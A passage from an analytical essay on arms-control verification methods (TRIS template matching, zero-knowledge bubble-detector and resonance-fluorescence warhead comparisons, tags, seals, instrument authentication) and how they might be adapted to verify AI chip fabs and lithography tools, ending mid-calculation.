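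Sandia's Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS) uses a cheaper sodium iodide detector, which blurs neighbouring gamma-ray energies together. In *Trusted Radiation Identification System* (2001), Seager, Mitchell and colleagues explain that TRIS reduces each spectrum to 17 broad energy groups. In *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2020), Glaser, Barak and colleagues give the number as 16. Either way, this is very little data for identifying a weapon. The Pantex plant has used a forerunner of TRIS since 1994 to confirm the identities of plutonium pits in storage containers.

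TRIS has two processors in a welded steel enclosure. The "red" one handles the secret spectrum, and the "black" one runs the operator's keypad and display. A steel plate separates them, and they communicate by light through pinholes. Once TRIS starts to measure an item, only whole numbers that stand for fixed messages pass between the processors. To prevent forgery, TRIS signs each template with a key calculated from two random numbers, one from each party, so neither can work out the key from its own number.

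To compare an item with a template, TRIS calculates a score that is roughly an average over the energy groups:

score = average of (item − template)² ÷ expected variance

If an item differs from the template only by random error, the score is about 1. TRIS reports a match for any score below 4, which allows a typical difference of up to twice the expected error. The expected variance allows for normal differences in isotopic composition between genuine items, so a host could hide changes small enough to fall within that allowance.

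Britain and the United States tried CIVET and TRIS on classified British objects in 2003, and NNSA concluded that both could significantly help monitor dismantlement. In 2013, the two countries used TRIS on the realistic warhead mock-up at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. NNSA says this helped determine the absolute sensitivity of TRIS templates, which would show how much material a host could remove before the match failed. In 2014, the teams rearranged the nuclear material into many new shapes to see how TRIS responded. NNSA's summary of the two campaigns gives no figure for the sensitivity, so outsiders can't judge how good a TRIS match is as evidence.

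Gamma-ray templates, like gamma-ray attributes, respond mainly to material near the surface, as Glaser and Göttsche (2016) note in *Low-resolution Gamma-ray Spectrometry for an Information Barrier*. A host could therefore change the inside of a thick component with less effect on the spectrum than a change near the surface would have.

Sandia has rebuilt TRIS twice. The first version had a commercial pulse analyser outside the sealed enclosure. The second, described in *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Merkle, Weber and colleagues, 2010), has the analyser inside. The third, described in *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024), has the red and black processors in separate enclosures.

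### A comparison that never measures the secret

CIVET and TRIS both collect secret data and then protect them. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue that such barriers make inspection systems complex and hard for either side to trust. Their alternative, published in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), compares two objects without anyone measuring the secret during the inspection. Their protocol uses the warhead itself, unlike the mathematical zero-knowledge proofs that Perry and Zhukov designed for warhead records.

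*A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) uses marbles to introduce the problem. Peggy has two cups with the same number of marbles and wants to prove this to Victor without telling him the number. Suppose each cup holds 37. Peggy secretly puts 63 marbles into each of two bags. Victor decides which bag to empty into which cup, then counts 100 marbles in each cup. If the cups really held 37 and 40, Peggy could prepare bags of 63 and 60, but half the time Victor would pair them wrongly and count 97 and 103.

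For a warhead, bubble detectors take the place of the cups. They have no electronics that either side could rig. Each is a glass tube of gel containing tiny droplets of superheated liquid. A fast neutron that hits a droplet can make it burst into a visible bubble. The bubbles stay in the gel, so a detector adds up all its exposures, including any from before the inspector arrived.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, set out the procedure:

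1. The host makes a batch of detectors. The inspector chooses which ones to use and can take the others home to test.
2. In private, the host takes neutron images of its warheads from many angles and at several neutron energies. It then preloads a set of detectors for each item by exposing them to the complement of the image. Where the warhead lets few neutrons through, the detector gets many beforehand, and vice versa.
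3. The inspector names an angle and an energy, and the host brings out the matching sets. The inspector decides at random which set goes behind which item, including the reference warhead.
4. A neutron beam passes through each item into the detectors, while both sides measure the beam's strength.
5. Both sides count the bubbles. If the items match, every detector should have about the same total as if no warhead had been there.

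Take one detector, with illustrative numbers. The parties have agreed on a total of 1,200 bubbles, and the reference warhead lets through enough neutrons to make 700:

500 preloaded + 700 through the warhead = 1,200

Random variation in such a count is about its square root, so the inspector sees 1,200, give or take 35, which is the same result an empty room would have given.

The size of the random variation must not reveal anything either. The host makes the preload with neutrons too, so the 500 preloaded bubbles vary by about 22, and the other 700 vary by about 26. The total varies by about 35 however it is divided (√(500 + 700) ≈ 35). If the host could load exactly 500 bubbles every time, only the other 700 would vary, and an inspector who repeated the test often enough could work out the 700 from that 26.

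Suppose the host presents a fake that lets through enough neutrons to make 850 bubbles. With an honest preload, the total is 1,350, which exceeds 1,200 by more than four times the normal variation. The host could prepare a set of detectors with a preload of 350 for the fake, but it can't control where that set goes. With one reference and one fake, the inspector puts that set behind the reference half the time, and the totals are then 1,050 for the reference and 1,350 for the fake.

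If a wrong pairing always showed up, a host would escape five rounds with a probability of (1/2)⁵, or about 3 percent. Philippe and colleagues also allow for noise. With n items, including the reference, and a chance β that a wrong pairing passes anyway, the host's chance of escape is at most:

1/n + β(1 − 1/n)

The host does best by making every item except the reference a fake. It escapes detection if its one honest preload is placed behind the reference (probability 1/n) or if noise hides the mismatch. For ten items and β = 0.1, its chance of escaping is at most 0.19. A second, independent round reduces this limit to about 0.04. For two items, the limit is 0.55 after one round and 0.05 after five, which is consistent with the 95 percent confidence that Glaser and Goldston give for five rounds.

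The protocol protects secrets only if the items match. If they don't, the bubble counts form a pattern that shows where the item differs from the reference. That should discourage cheating, but an honest host that put a warhead in slightly the wrong place would also reveal something. Glaser and Goldston suggest photographing the detectors without developing the film. The host could check the detectors privately before letting the inspector count the bubbles, and developing the film later would show any tampering in between.

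### The experiments

Philippe and colleagues tested the idea at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory with two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium in place of a warhead. They hid the cubes under an aluminium hood, put a row of seven detectors behind them and irradiated the cubes with 14-million-electronvolt neutrons. Each test combined ten exposures, for a target of 1,191 bubbles per detector. The score below is the sum of the squared differences from the target, divided by the expected variance, and should be about 7 for a match.

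| Item under the hood | Score | Chance of a genuine item scoring at least this high |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 6.6 | 47% |
| Cubes swapped left to right | 453.4 | Practically zero |
| One steel cube added | 132.7 | Practically zero |
| One steel cube removed | 87.8 | Practically zero |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 17.9 | 1.3% |

The aluminium cube would have passed if the parties had agreed to reject only items whose scores a genuine item would reach less than once in 100 tests. Philippe and colleagues recommend a tighter criterion or repeated tests. They used one angle, one energy and no nuclear material, so the experiment shows that bubble counts add up as the theory requires, but not that the method would catch a well-made fake warhead.

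Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2018) point out that a host could fool Princeton's original method by replacing the plutonium with a material that stops fast neutrons equally well. Their paper, *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, reports a test of a different method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Each isotope absorbs and re-emits gamma rays at a few characteristic energies. In the MIT method, a gamma-ray beam passes through the object and strikes a foil that contains the same isotopes. The more of an isotope the object contains, the less of the beam reaches the foil at that isotope's energies, so the foil gives off fewer gamma rays at those energies. Thick lead keeps the detectors from measuring the object directly.

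The foil acts as the encryption key, because only the host knows its thickness:

peak height = foil's response × share of the beam that gets through the object

A peak of 300 could come from a response of 600 and an object that lets half the beam through, or from a response of 400 and an object that lets three-quarters through. But two identical objects still give the same peak as long as the foil stays the same.

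The stand-in warheads were plates of depleted uranium between slabs of plastic. Vavrek and colleagues made fakes by replacing some or all of the uranium with lead that matched its mass per unit area to within 1 percent. Three fakes made entirely with lead differed from the reference by 7.9 to 10.7 standard errors, and one with half its uranium replaced differed by 4.6. A genuine item measured on another day differed by 1.7, mainly because the beam had changed. An alarm threshold of 3 standard errors would have classified all five items correctly, with about an hour of measurement per object.

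Real warheads are thicker, and the isotopes that matter fluoresce more weakly. Vavrek and colleagues estimate that a dedicated facility costing about $5 million could check one uranium design in 15 to 20 minutes per angle, and that their worst plutonium case would take about five hours.

The MIT method also gives inspectors more information, because they see the encrypted spectrum. One isotope produces several peaks, so an inspector might collect enough equations to solve for the thickness of the warhead, much as the wafer and exposure totals revealed the number of exposures per wafer. The host can put plates of secret thickness in the beam, so the calculation gives only the combined thickness of the warhead and plates. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads*, Kemp, who led the original MIT proposal, called it "the first unspoofable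 warhead verification system". The 2018 paper, however, says the method is not zero-knowledge. I-Connect007's *How to Dismantle a Nuclear Bomb* reports a later MIT experiment that used neutron beams and an isotopic filter as the key.

The most recent demonstration does not need a preload. In *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*, Sweany, Marleau and colleagues (2025) measure the neutrons that two items emit on their own, through a mask with an antisymmetric pattern. The signals from identical items fill in each other's gaps, so the count stays level. A count above or below set limits means that the items differ. In 20 laboratory trials, matching items set off false alarms about as often as the model predicted. For items that didn't match, Sweany and colleagues judge the alarm rate high enough to encourage compliance, a lower standard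 than catching every fake. Vavrek and colleagues had criticized an earlier Sandia system of this general type because nobody had shown that it could resist a neutron source of similar shape and strength.

### Who vouches for the reference?

If the reference is a fake, every copy of that fake will pass and the real warheads will fail. Glaser says in a Princeton University article, "You just need to know that one warhead is good," but none of these instruments can confirm that. Vavrek and colleagues say that how to confirm it is an open question, and that a complete answer would require classified knowledge of how a country handles its stockpile.

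The usual suggestion is to take the reference from a deployed weapon, because a state that relies on its missiles for deterrence is unlikely to arm many of them with dummies. Inspectors would arrive unannounced at a missile base and choose a warhead from a missile on active duty. The state might still arm a few missiles with dummies. If one missile in ten carried a dummy, a single random choice would pick a dummy 10 percent of the time. If inspectors chose three warheads at random and compared them with each other, all three would be dummies only 0.1 percent of the time.

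Another option, from Kane and colleagues, is to measure many stored items that the host has declared to be the same type and derive the template from the results. This would expose a few odd items among many genuine warheads, but it would fail if the host had filled the store with identical fakes.

### What a fab could compare

Finished AI chips would make much better references than warheads, because an inspector can test a chip by switching it on but can't test a warhead that way. The inspector could choose a chip at random from a working data centre and confirm that it runs AI software at the expected speed. The fab uses discussed below are untested illustrations.

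Comparing lithography masks might be more efficient than comparing chips. One mask prints thousands of wafers, so inspectors would have to check dozens of masks instead of millions of chips. The reference could be the mask set that printed a batch of chips they had already tested. A mask also stays still, so the preload could be adapted for it. The host would expose a photographic plate to the negative of the reference mask, and the inspector would then expose the same plate through the mask under test. If the two masks matched, the plate would come out an even grey. But the alignment would have to be extremely precise, since a shift of a fraction of a micrometre would outline every edge of the customer's design. The host could also swap masks after the test unless inspectors sealed or tracked them.

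A running process is much harder to compare. Inspectors could record a tool's power use and gas flows during a trusted run and use the recording as a template for the recipe. (Recognising an individual machine is a separate problem.) TRIS-style matching behind a barrier might work with such a template, but the preloaded detector has no obvious equivalent for a running process.

A bubble count is the same whatever order the bubbles form in, but the result of a recipe depends on the order of its steps. Running one gas for thirty seconds and then another for fifty gives the same totals as running them in the opposite order, but produces a different wafer. A complement would therefore have to cancel the signal moment by moment, and the host would have to predict each run in advance. The preloads in the Princeton experiment were accurate to within 2 percent. Fabs often adjust their recipes between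 batches to correct for drift, which also changes the expected signal.

The random choice is also a problem because a wafer goes through each step only once, whereas inspectors can keep a warhead next to the reference while they shuffle the detectors and repeat the test. Inspectors could perhaps compare two tools running the same recipe at the same moment, as Sweany and colleagues compare two items, but two tools making the same forbidden product would also match.

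Comparing items with a reference also doesn't show how many were made. If a host declares 20,000 wafers of an approved chip and makes 22,000, the extra 2,000 will match the reference as well as the others do. Templates could help detect mislabelled products, but not overproduction.

The method looks most useful for finished chips, particularly under a rule that a fab may make only authorised designs. Suppose a plant ships 100,000 chips a month under an approved label and 1 percent of them are a different design. A random sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one mislabelled chip (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). An instrument behind a barrier could compare each sampled chip with the reference, using X-ray images or responses to the same electrical test signals, and show only whether they matched. It would need to tolerate some differences, as TRIS does, because chips of one design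 carry different serial numbers and may have different faulty sections switched off.

If a design is not on sale, its reference could come from a procedure that Vanier and colleagues suggested for checking the chips inside CIVET. They proposed choosing chips at random from a large batch, using one and taking others apart. For a secret design, a laboratory that the design's owner also trusted could take the chips apart, and an intact chip from the same batch would become the reference.

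Many cases would not need a zero-knowledge comparison. A phone chip is usually much smaller than an AI chip, so a limit on die area might tell them apart, though not if someone built an AI processor from several small dies. Once a chip is on the open market, a rival can buy one and take it apart, so the host has less to hide. The strongest case for a zero-knowledge comparison is probably a chip that a cloud company designs for its own data centres and never sells. If inspectors had to confirm that nobody had altered a small security feature on such a chip, they would need to compare details a few nanometres across, whereas the smallest change in the Princeton experiment was a two-inch cube.

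## Confirming the identity of fabrication tools

A counter on a lithography machine supports a host's declaration only if the machine is the one on the host's list. Inspectors could draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate count if the host has moved the counter to an idle machine, or has made the original machine faster since they last saw it.

"Tool identity" can mean any of four claims, each of which needs different evidence.

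| Claim | Evidence for it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| This is the same machine as last time | Tags, seals, physical fingerprints | What the machine was to begin with |
| It is the declared model | Serial numbers, the maker's delivery records, a look at the hardware | Upgrades since delivery |
| It has the declared capability | Performance tests, parts lists, software version | Whether the host held the machine back during the test |
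| There are no others | Delivery records, floor-plan checks, gate monitoring, intelligence | Tools missing from everyone's records |

An inspector could confirm that a lithography tool is the same machine as last year and the declared model, and still be badly wrong about what it can print. Fedasiuk and Torres report that SMIC has been testing a tool designed for 28-nanometre chips and is using it for 7-nanometre ones.

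Fedasiuk and Torres want export rules to depend on measurable properties instead of the buyer's stated purpose. Their list includes the wavelength, the lens aperture, whether the machine prints through water, and overlay accuracy, which is how precisely it lines up one pattern with the pattern beneath. Treaty inspectors could use the same list, though the aperture is less decisive than it looks. The finest lines a machine can print in one exposure depend on:

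half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, and k depends on the process but can't go below 0.25. A wavelength of 193 nanometres, a numerical aperture of 1.35 and a k of 0.28 give a half-pitch of 40 nanometres. The densest wiring on a 7-nanometre-class chip is about twice as fine. Fabs print it with repeated exposures, fitting each set of lines between the previous ones, which requires very accurate overlay.

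In a hypothetical test of overlay, inspectors could have the machine print two agreed patterns on a blank wafer. The test would use no production recipe or customer design, and an information barrier could reduce the result to a yes or no. But a host could loosen the calibration beforehand to make its machine look less capable, so the test could only establish a minimum level of performance, and a poor result would prove very little. Inspectors worried about hidden capability would learn more from the machine's parts and software.

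### Tags on the machine and in its metal

In the 1990s Sandia developed the reflective particle tag for START, the treaty that cut American and Soviet strategic weapons. *Passive Optical Tag for Complex Geometric Applications with Non-Contact Reader*, by Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues, describes the tag as a patch of clear adhesive full of particles of hematite, a shiny iron mineral. An inspector docks a camera onto a small frame around the patch and photographs the reflections under light from four angles. On the next visit, the inspector takes the same four photographs and compares them with the originals.

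According to Smartt and colleagues, the tag has resisted copying, counterfeiting and undetected removal. Its pattern changes completely if the camera moves even slightly, which makes the tag hard to forge but also hard to read. According to NNSA, the teams at the 2008 Burghfield exercise saw the benefit of standard tools for aligning new images of tags and seals with the originals.

Reading the tag would expose no process data, because the docked camera records only the patch. Sandia has also worked on a reader that doesn't touch the tag, which some hosts would prefer, but its camera might capture the rest of the room. A fab would also have to approve the adhesive, since chemical vapours can spoil wafers. The main weakness is that a tag identifies only what it is stuck to. If that is a removable panel, the host can move the panel to another machine.

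An ultrasonic intrinsic tag avoids this problem by using the metal itself as the tag. A probe sends sound into the surface and records echoes from the grain underneath, which differs from one piece of metal to the next. *Ultrasonic Intrinsic Tagging for Nuclear Disarmament* (Good, Simpkins et al., 2003) reports a blind test at Pantex with five dummy B61 bombs. Pantex staff chose a bomb, covered its label and took it to another room, where the researchers had to match it to stored signatures. All ten of their decisions were correct, but the test was small. A tag reader that was wrong one time in five would still get all ten right about 11 percent of the time.

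The reader scores a perfect match as 0 and unrelated metal as about 1, and accepts anything below 0.6. True matches in the blind test generally scored 0.3 to 0.4 rather than the more usual 0.1, and the team couldn't identify the source of the extra noise. The probe also had to return to within half a millimetre of the same spot, so the team built a fixture that clamped onto the bomb's lifting lugs. The fixture didn't fit a sixth dummy, which had an irregular surface. *Ultrasonic Intrinsic Tagging for Unique Item Identification* (Good, Tanner and colleagues, 2016) describes a later handheld probe that took a signature in under a second and sorted five pieces of stainless steel.

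The main frame is the obvious place to take an ultrasonic reading on a fab tool. The echoes would contain no information about the process, but the probe needs a film of gel, and a cleanroom's owner might object to the gel more than to the inspection.

Some hosts may refuse to have anything attached to their tools. *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* (DeLand, Glaser et al., 2017) revisits the "buddy tag", which stands next to an item instead of on it. The host receives one tag for each item it is allowed to own and has to show a tag beside every item when inspectors arrive. A motion sensor shows whether someone has just brought the tag in from another site. Buddy tags limit the number of items but don't identify them. *A Fresh Look at the Buddy-Tag Concept* (Glaser, DeLand et al., 2016) acknowledges that the basic version would not detect a host swapping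 real warheads for mock-ups.

### Seals and enclosures

A seal shows whether someone has opened something, but it doesn't keep them out. The Cobra seal, which the IAEA uses, is a loop of plastic cable containing many optical fibres. Closing the seal pushes a serrated blade through the cable and cuts some of the fibres at random (Harvey, *An In Situ Verifiable Security Seal System for International Safeguards*). The uncut fibres produce a unique pattern of light, which a camera records. A replacement seal produces a different pattern.

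Inspectors can check a Cobra seal on the spot. *Material Sealing and Monitoring* (Hymel, 2014) reports that the IAEA used about 1,200 of them a year and about 18,000 cheaper metal seals, which it had to take back to headquarters to verify. It also describes active seals, which have their own power, monitor a fibre loop and record when someone opens it. *Tamper-indicating quantum optical seals* warns that an intruder could defeat a fibre-optic sensor by replicating the light that passes through it.

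Seals work best on things that nobody should open, and engineers routinely open fabrication tools. Almost every broken seal on a service panel would have an innocent explanation. An active seal would also record the time of each opening, which would reveal when the machine was stopped. A passive seal would expose less, because it shows only that someone has opened the panel since the last visit. The best places for seals within a tool are probably compartments that stay closed between major services, such as the housing around the lens.

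A tamper-indicating enclosure reveals tampering with its walls as well as its door, such as drilling through the side. Smartt and Gastelum (2015), in *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey*, describe walls containing optical fibres, which stop carrying light when cut, and walls of anodised aluminium, which show bare metal where the surface has been scratched through. Inspectors check the fibres with a light signal and the aluminium by eye.

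Ordinary wear in an industrial plant can scratch or break such surfaces and look like tampering. *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures with Visually Obvious Tamper Response* says current inspections are slow and often rely on subjective judgement. Sandia proposes a material that can't be repaired and "bleeds" colour when pierced.

The host's cabinets are harder to protect, because the host may not allow new coatings or changes to the walls. Smartt and Gastelum suggest using eddy-current readings instead. The instrument induces small currents in a metal wall and compares the response with an earlier one, since drilling or welding changes the metal's electrical and magnetic properties. A reading taken while the tool was off would contain no process data, but a running tool has its own electrical fields, so a fab owner would probably insist on taking readings during maintenance.

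The enclosure can be as large as a room. In the 2011 US–UK exercise, NNSA and its British partners surrounded the dismantlement work with a "Room-within-a-Room" made of cameras, tamper-indicating panels, seals, unique identifiers and radiation portals. A fab could put a similar boundary around its lithography area, but the cameras would have to face outwards to avoid recording the wafers' route.

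### Identities in the electronics and the lens

Factory software can already request a tool's model name and software version. The reply is two short pieces of text that expose no recipe, but they are weak evidence of the tool's identity because anyone who controls the tool's software can change them.

A secret key in a chip on the tool's controller would be much harder to fake. The inspector sends a new random number, and the chip returns:

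signature = sign(secret key, random number)

The inspector checks the signature with a matching public key from the toolmaker. Replaying an old signature won't work, because the number is different each time. The signature contains no process data, but the tool's normal network connection could also carry the tool's logs, so the host would want a separate port that passed only the number and the signature.

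This proves that the chip is at the other end of the cable, but not that it is in the right machine. A host could unplug the controller board and install it elsewhere, or pass the number along to a machine in another building. To prevent this, the parties would need to fix the chip to the frame inside a tamper-indicating enclosure and connect to it directly.

Some chips use a physical unclonable function, which derives the key from tiny random differences in the chip's own circuits, so there is no stored key to steal. Machine Design's *hightech seal provides another level of security* (2015) describes a Sandia seal, about the size of a credit card, that uses manufacturing defects in the same way. Heat and ageing alter the circuits slightly, so without error correction the chip will eventually fail to reproduce the key. With some designs, an attacker who records enough inputs and responses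 can also train software to predict the rest. Even without these weaknesses, the function would identify only the chip, not the fabrication tool it is attached to.

The projection lens might make a better fingerprint. Each lens distorts the image slightly in its own way, and fab engineers measure the distortion so that patterns from different machines line up. Inspectors could print a grid on a blank wafer and compare it with one printed on an earlier visit. Nobody has tested this as a way to verify a treaty, and it might fail because the machine's software corrects much of the distortion and engineers readjust the machine after servicing. Production wafers would show the same distortion but would also reveal a great deal about the process, so inspectors would need blank wafers and probably template matching behind an information barrier.

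### Ten years of one lithography machine

Suppose inspectors tag a DUV lithography machine when it is new. In year three, engineers replace the light source. In year five, they install a new stage (the platform that moves the wafer) and new software, which together raise the speed from 275 to 330 wafers an hour. In year eight, they replace the controller. After ten years, only the frame and lens are original. This history is invented, but both speeds fall within the range Fedasiuk and Torres give for a common model.

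A tag on the frame would still match, and it would be reasonable to call this the same machine, but it would no longer have the capability that the host originally declared. Running without a break, it could make about 2.4 million exposures a year at 275 wafers an hour and about 2.9 million at 330. If each wafer needs 80 exposures, the difference is enough for another 6,000 wafers a year, so inspectors who relied on the original specification would set their ceiling on production too low.

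The frame could therefore support the first claim, and the other major parts, each with its own tag, could support the third. The lens sets the aperture, the stage affects speed and overlay, the light source limits the speed, and the software controls all of them. *Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components* proposes tagging the individual components of security equipment, because swapping in an identical component is one of the easiest ways to defeat it. A simple rule would be to treat a machine with a new frame as a new machine, which the host has to declare again, and to record any other new part in a service log.

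Each log entry would list the machine, the parts installed and removed, the software version before and after, and the seals that engineers broke and replaced. Inspectors could confirm the version by comparing a hash of the installed program with one from the toolmaker. The hash should cover only the program, not the fab's recipes. The host could use commitments, as in Perry and Zhukov's warhead passports, to keep the fault description and the length of the stoppage private. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023) reports a proof-of-concept demonstration of a warhead-tracking system in December 2022, but a log for fab tools would be a new application.

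The log also has to track removed parts. By year ten, the host in this example has removed a light source, a stage and a controller. With a frame and a lens from elsewhere, it would have much of an undeclared second machine. The inspectors would want to see the removed parts destroyed or returned to their makers.

Logging would be a lot of work. If all the tools in a 400-tool fab needed servicing every six months, as the more advanced DUV machines do, there would be 800 visits a year, or about 15 a week. Inspectors couldn't attend them all, so they would need someone else to confirm the entries. The toolmaker's engineers could do this, since they are often there already.

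ASML knows a good deal about its machines. TNW (2024) quotes the company as saying that its software "steers and controls" all its lithography systems. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* says its support engineers use AI to diagnose machines in the field. Taipei Times (2024) carried a report, based on unnamed sources, that ASML can remotely force an EUV machine to shut down through the regular servicing and updates it needs. ASML declined to comment. These sources don't establish how much the company sees between service visits, or whether every customer leaves a remote connection open.

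The company must also keep records of what it sells for existing machines. *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* reports €8.2 billion in sales of service and field options in 2025, up from €6.5 billion, partly because of more upgrades to EUV machines. heise online's *Lithography systems* reports strong interest in upgrades that make existing machines expose wafers faster, so the invented machine's history is fairly ordinary.

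A monitoring party could compare those records with the host's log. But ASML earns money from the host and answers to governments that restrict its exports, so neither side would consider it neutral. A host might also object to a remote connection that could switch off its machines.

The toolmaker may not be available to confirm a tool's identity. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would stop ASML from servicing the immersion DUV machines, which print through water, that it has already sold to China. Huxiu's *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026) puts their number at about 343 and reports that the bill counts remote support, calibration and software updates as servicing. ASML's chief executive argues that other technicians could take over and that a ban would push China to build its own maintenance industry, permanently ending ASML's influence. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over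 ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the Dutch government has formally rejected the bill. If ASML's engineers stopped visiting, the outsiders who know the machines best could no longer vouch for a Chinese fab's service logs.

### Checking 60 tools out of 400

Reading every tag at every visit would take too long, so inspectors would check a random sample. Suppose, for illustration, that a host has declared 400 tools and secretly swapped 8 of them, and that inspectors check 60. The chance that they miss all eight is:

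(340/400) × (339/399) × … × (333/393) ≈ 0.27

They therefore have about a 73 percent chance of finding at least one swapped tool. They would have to check 124 tools to raise that chance to 95 percent. If the host had swapped only one, a sample of 60 would include it just 15 percent of the time.

These figures assume that the readings are always right. If the reader missed one swapped tool in ten, the 73 percent would fall to about 69 percent. False alarms would be a bigger nuisance, because a reader that wrongly rejected 1 percent of genuine tools would produce at least one false alarm in 45 percent of such inspections. The parties would therefore need to agree on a second test.

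Four inspections, each with a new random sample, would find at least one of the eight swapped tools more than 99 percent of the time, if the host left them in place. The inspectors could also check every lithography machine and sample only the rest, because a swapped lithography machine matters far more than a swapped cleaning tool.

The inspectors draw their 60 tools from the host's list, so the sample cannot include a tool that the host never declared. Checking all 400 tools on the list would not reveal an undeclared tool either.

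Delivery records come from outside the list. The calculation resembles the one for wafers:

missing tools = delivered − located − scrapped

If ASML had delivered 343 machines to a country, and inspectors had located 335 and seen proof that the owners had scrapped 5, they would still have to find 3 (the last two figures are invented). Comparing delivery records with inspections works well for lithography because ASML makes about 90 percent of immersion machines and all EUV machines. It works less well for deposition and etching tools, some of which come from Chinese companies. If the host is China, those companies' sales records are nearly the same as another declaration by the host. Smugglers could also bring in a machine as parts. Fedasiuk and Torres consider this a real risk, though they say assembling a machine is much harder than buying it whole.

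Inspectors could try to find undeclared tools directly by checking the fab against its floor plan. Besides looking for secret rooms, as in Baker's scheme, they could look for power, gas or exhaust lines that lead to something not on the plan. Tags simplify the search, because once every declared tool has one, any untagged tool is a violation. The host could cover its sensitive equipment during the visit as long as each tag stayed visible.

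Gate monitoring would catch large machines entering a fab, such as an EUV machine, which is about the size of a city bus. It would catch parts less reliably, because fabs constantly receive spares.

A dispute in June 2026 showed how hard it is to settle this kind of question. US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML executives that Washington believed an EUV machine could be operating in China, where ASML has never had permission to sell one. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the company denied it. Under a treaty, inspectors could have visited every EUV machine on ASML's list of deliveries. If all of them had been in place, any EUV machine in China would have to have been built from parts.

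## How two rivals can both trust one instrument

After inspectors confirm that a lithography machine is the right one, both they and the host still have to trust the monitor attached to it. The inspectors worry that it will report too few exposures, and the host worries that it will record details of the manufacturing process as well as the number of exposures.

The host certifies equipment to assure itself that the equipment is safe and will not leak secrets. The monitoring party authenticates the equipment to assure itself that nobody has altered it and that its reports are true. Marleau (2015), in *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols*, applies both terms to the whole system, including whether a relevant measurement took place at all. An accurate wafer counter on a disused stretch of track would therefore fail authentication.

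Either process is fairly easy on its own. The host could take an instrument into a closed laboratory and look for a hidden transmitter, and the monitoring party could do the same to look for rigged software. But anyone who can examine an instrument in private can also alter it. The inspectors can't rule out a changed program if the host has it last, and the host can't rule out a hidden transmitter if the inspectors do. In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) expect both sides to want the final access.

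Examining the instrument together would prevent secret changes, but it would also show each side how the other searches for flaws. In the slides, MacArthur and colleagues recommend that the parties share access points, such as a removable panel, but keep their examination procedures to themselves. Inspectors also can't count on taking the instrument home to examine afterwards, because a host is unlikely to release a device that has measured something secret.

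### Who supplies the equipment

Inspectors design, build and authenticate most IAEA safeguards equipment before the host can certify it. The American flow monitors at Seversk followed the same pattern. By contrast, the host built and certified the six-attribute instrument at Los Alamos, and MacArthur and colleagues say that in such cases the monitoring party's opportunity to authenticate is often very constrained.

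In joint development, the two sides design the instrument together, share as much of the building and testing as they can, and each keep an identical reference copy. Among the plutonium instruments, AVNG came closest to this, but MacArthur and colleagues say that work on it explored some of the issues and was not a true joint development. Starting jointly also matters because authentication is hard to add later. *Information barriers and authentication* (2001), a Los Alamos paper, calls for continual attention to authentication during development.

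The host demands total confidence that nothing will leak, while the monitoring party settles for "appropriate" confidence in the result. MacArthur and colleagues give two reasons why this favors the host less than it seems to. Either side can veto the design, and most agreements are reciprocal, so the host will later be the inspector. The second reason would be weaker for fabs if only one party had advanced ones.

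The paper also assumes that both governments are committed to the agreement, and does not consider what happens if one is not. This assumption is reasonable at the design stage, since neither side has to co-operate on an instrument it doesn't want, but less so once the instrument is in use, because the purpose of authentication is to catch a host that is not committed.

The two sides want similar designs. MacArthur and colleagues list 14 principles, ten of which matter to both sides. The shared principles include simple, modular construction, as few functions as possible, parts that anyone can inspect, and documentation complete enough for an outsider to build a copy. Only the host insists that the instrument hold no secrets when switched off and release none when it breaks. The monitoring party cares more about detecting tampering and controlling access, because the instrument sits in the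 host's building.

Neither side may include a "black box", meaning any part or procedure that the other does not fully understand. In the slides, this rule also covers secret keys. That would be awkward for a fab monitor, which might need a key to sign its reports over several years. One possible compromise is a signing key like the one in TRIS, to which each party contributes a random number.

### The six steps

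MacArthur and colleagues propose that the monitoring party examine an identical copy instead of the instrument it will use:

1. The two sides develop the instrument together.
2. The host certifies several copies in private.
3. The monitoring party chooses one copy at random for use and one or more others to take home. The parties store the rest under joint seal as spares.
4. The monitoring party examines its copies in its own laboratory, for as long as it likes and by any method, including taking them apart.
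5. Both sides test the chosen instrument at the host's site.
6. They use it for the inspection.

The host is the last to have the working instrument to itself, in step 2. The host can rig copies then, but it doesn't know which copy the inspectors will use and which they will dismantle. The inspectors never have the working instrument to themselves, so they can't plant anything in it after certification.

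MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, warn against treating random selection as a panacea. It moves the hard work of examination to a better time and place, but the monitoring party must be sure that nobody alters or swaps either copy after the selection. That is difficult if the working instrument is a large machine far inside the host's country. The paper suggests building instruments from modules, so that the parties can select and transport one part at a time. The modules shouldn't be too small, because small items are easy to lose track of.

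### How often a rigged copy gets through

Suppose there are n copies, of which the host has rigged k. The inspectors use one and examine m others. If an examination always finds rigging, the host succeeds with a probability of:

(k/n) × C(n−k, m) ÷ C(n−1, m)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The first part of the formula is the chance that the inspectors pick a rigged copy for use. The second is the chance that every copy they examine is honest, given that they have already picked a rigged one. With ten copies and three examinations, the results are:

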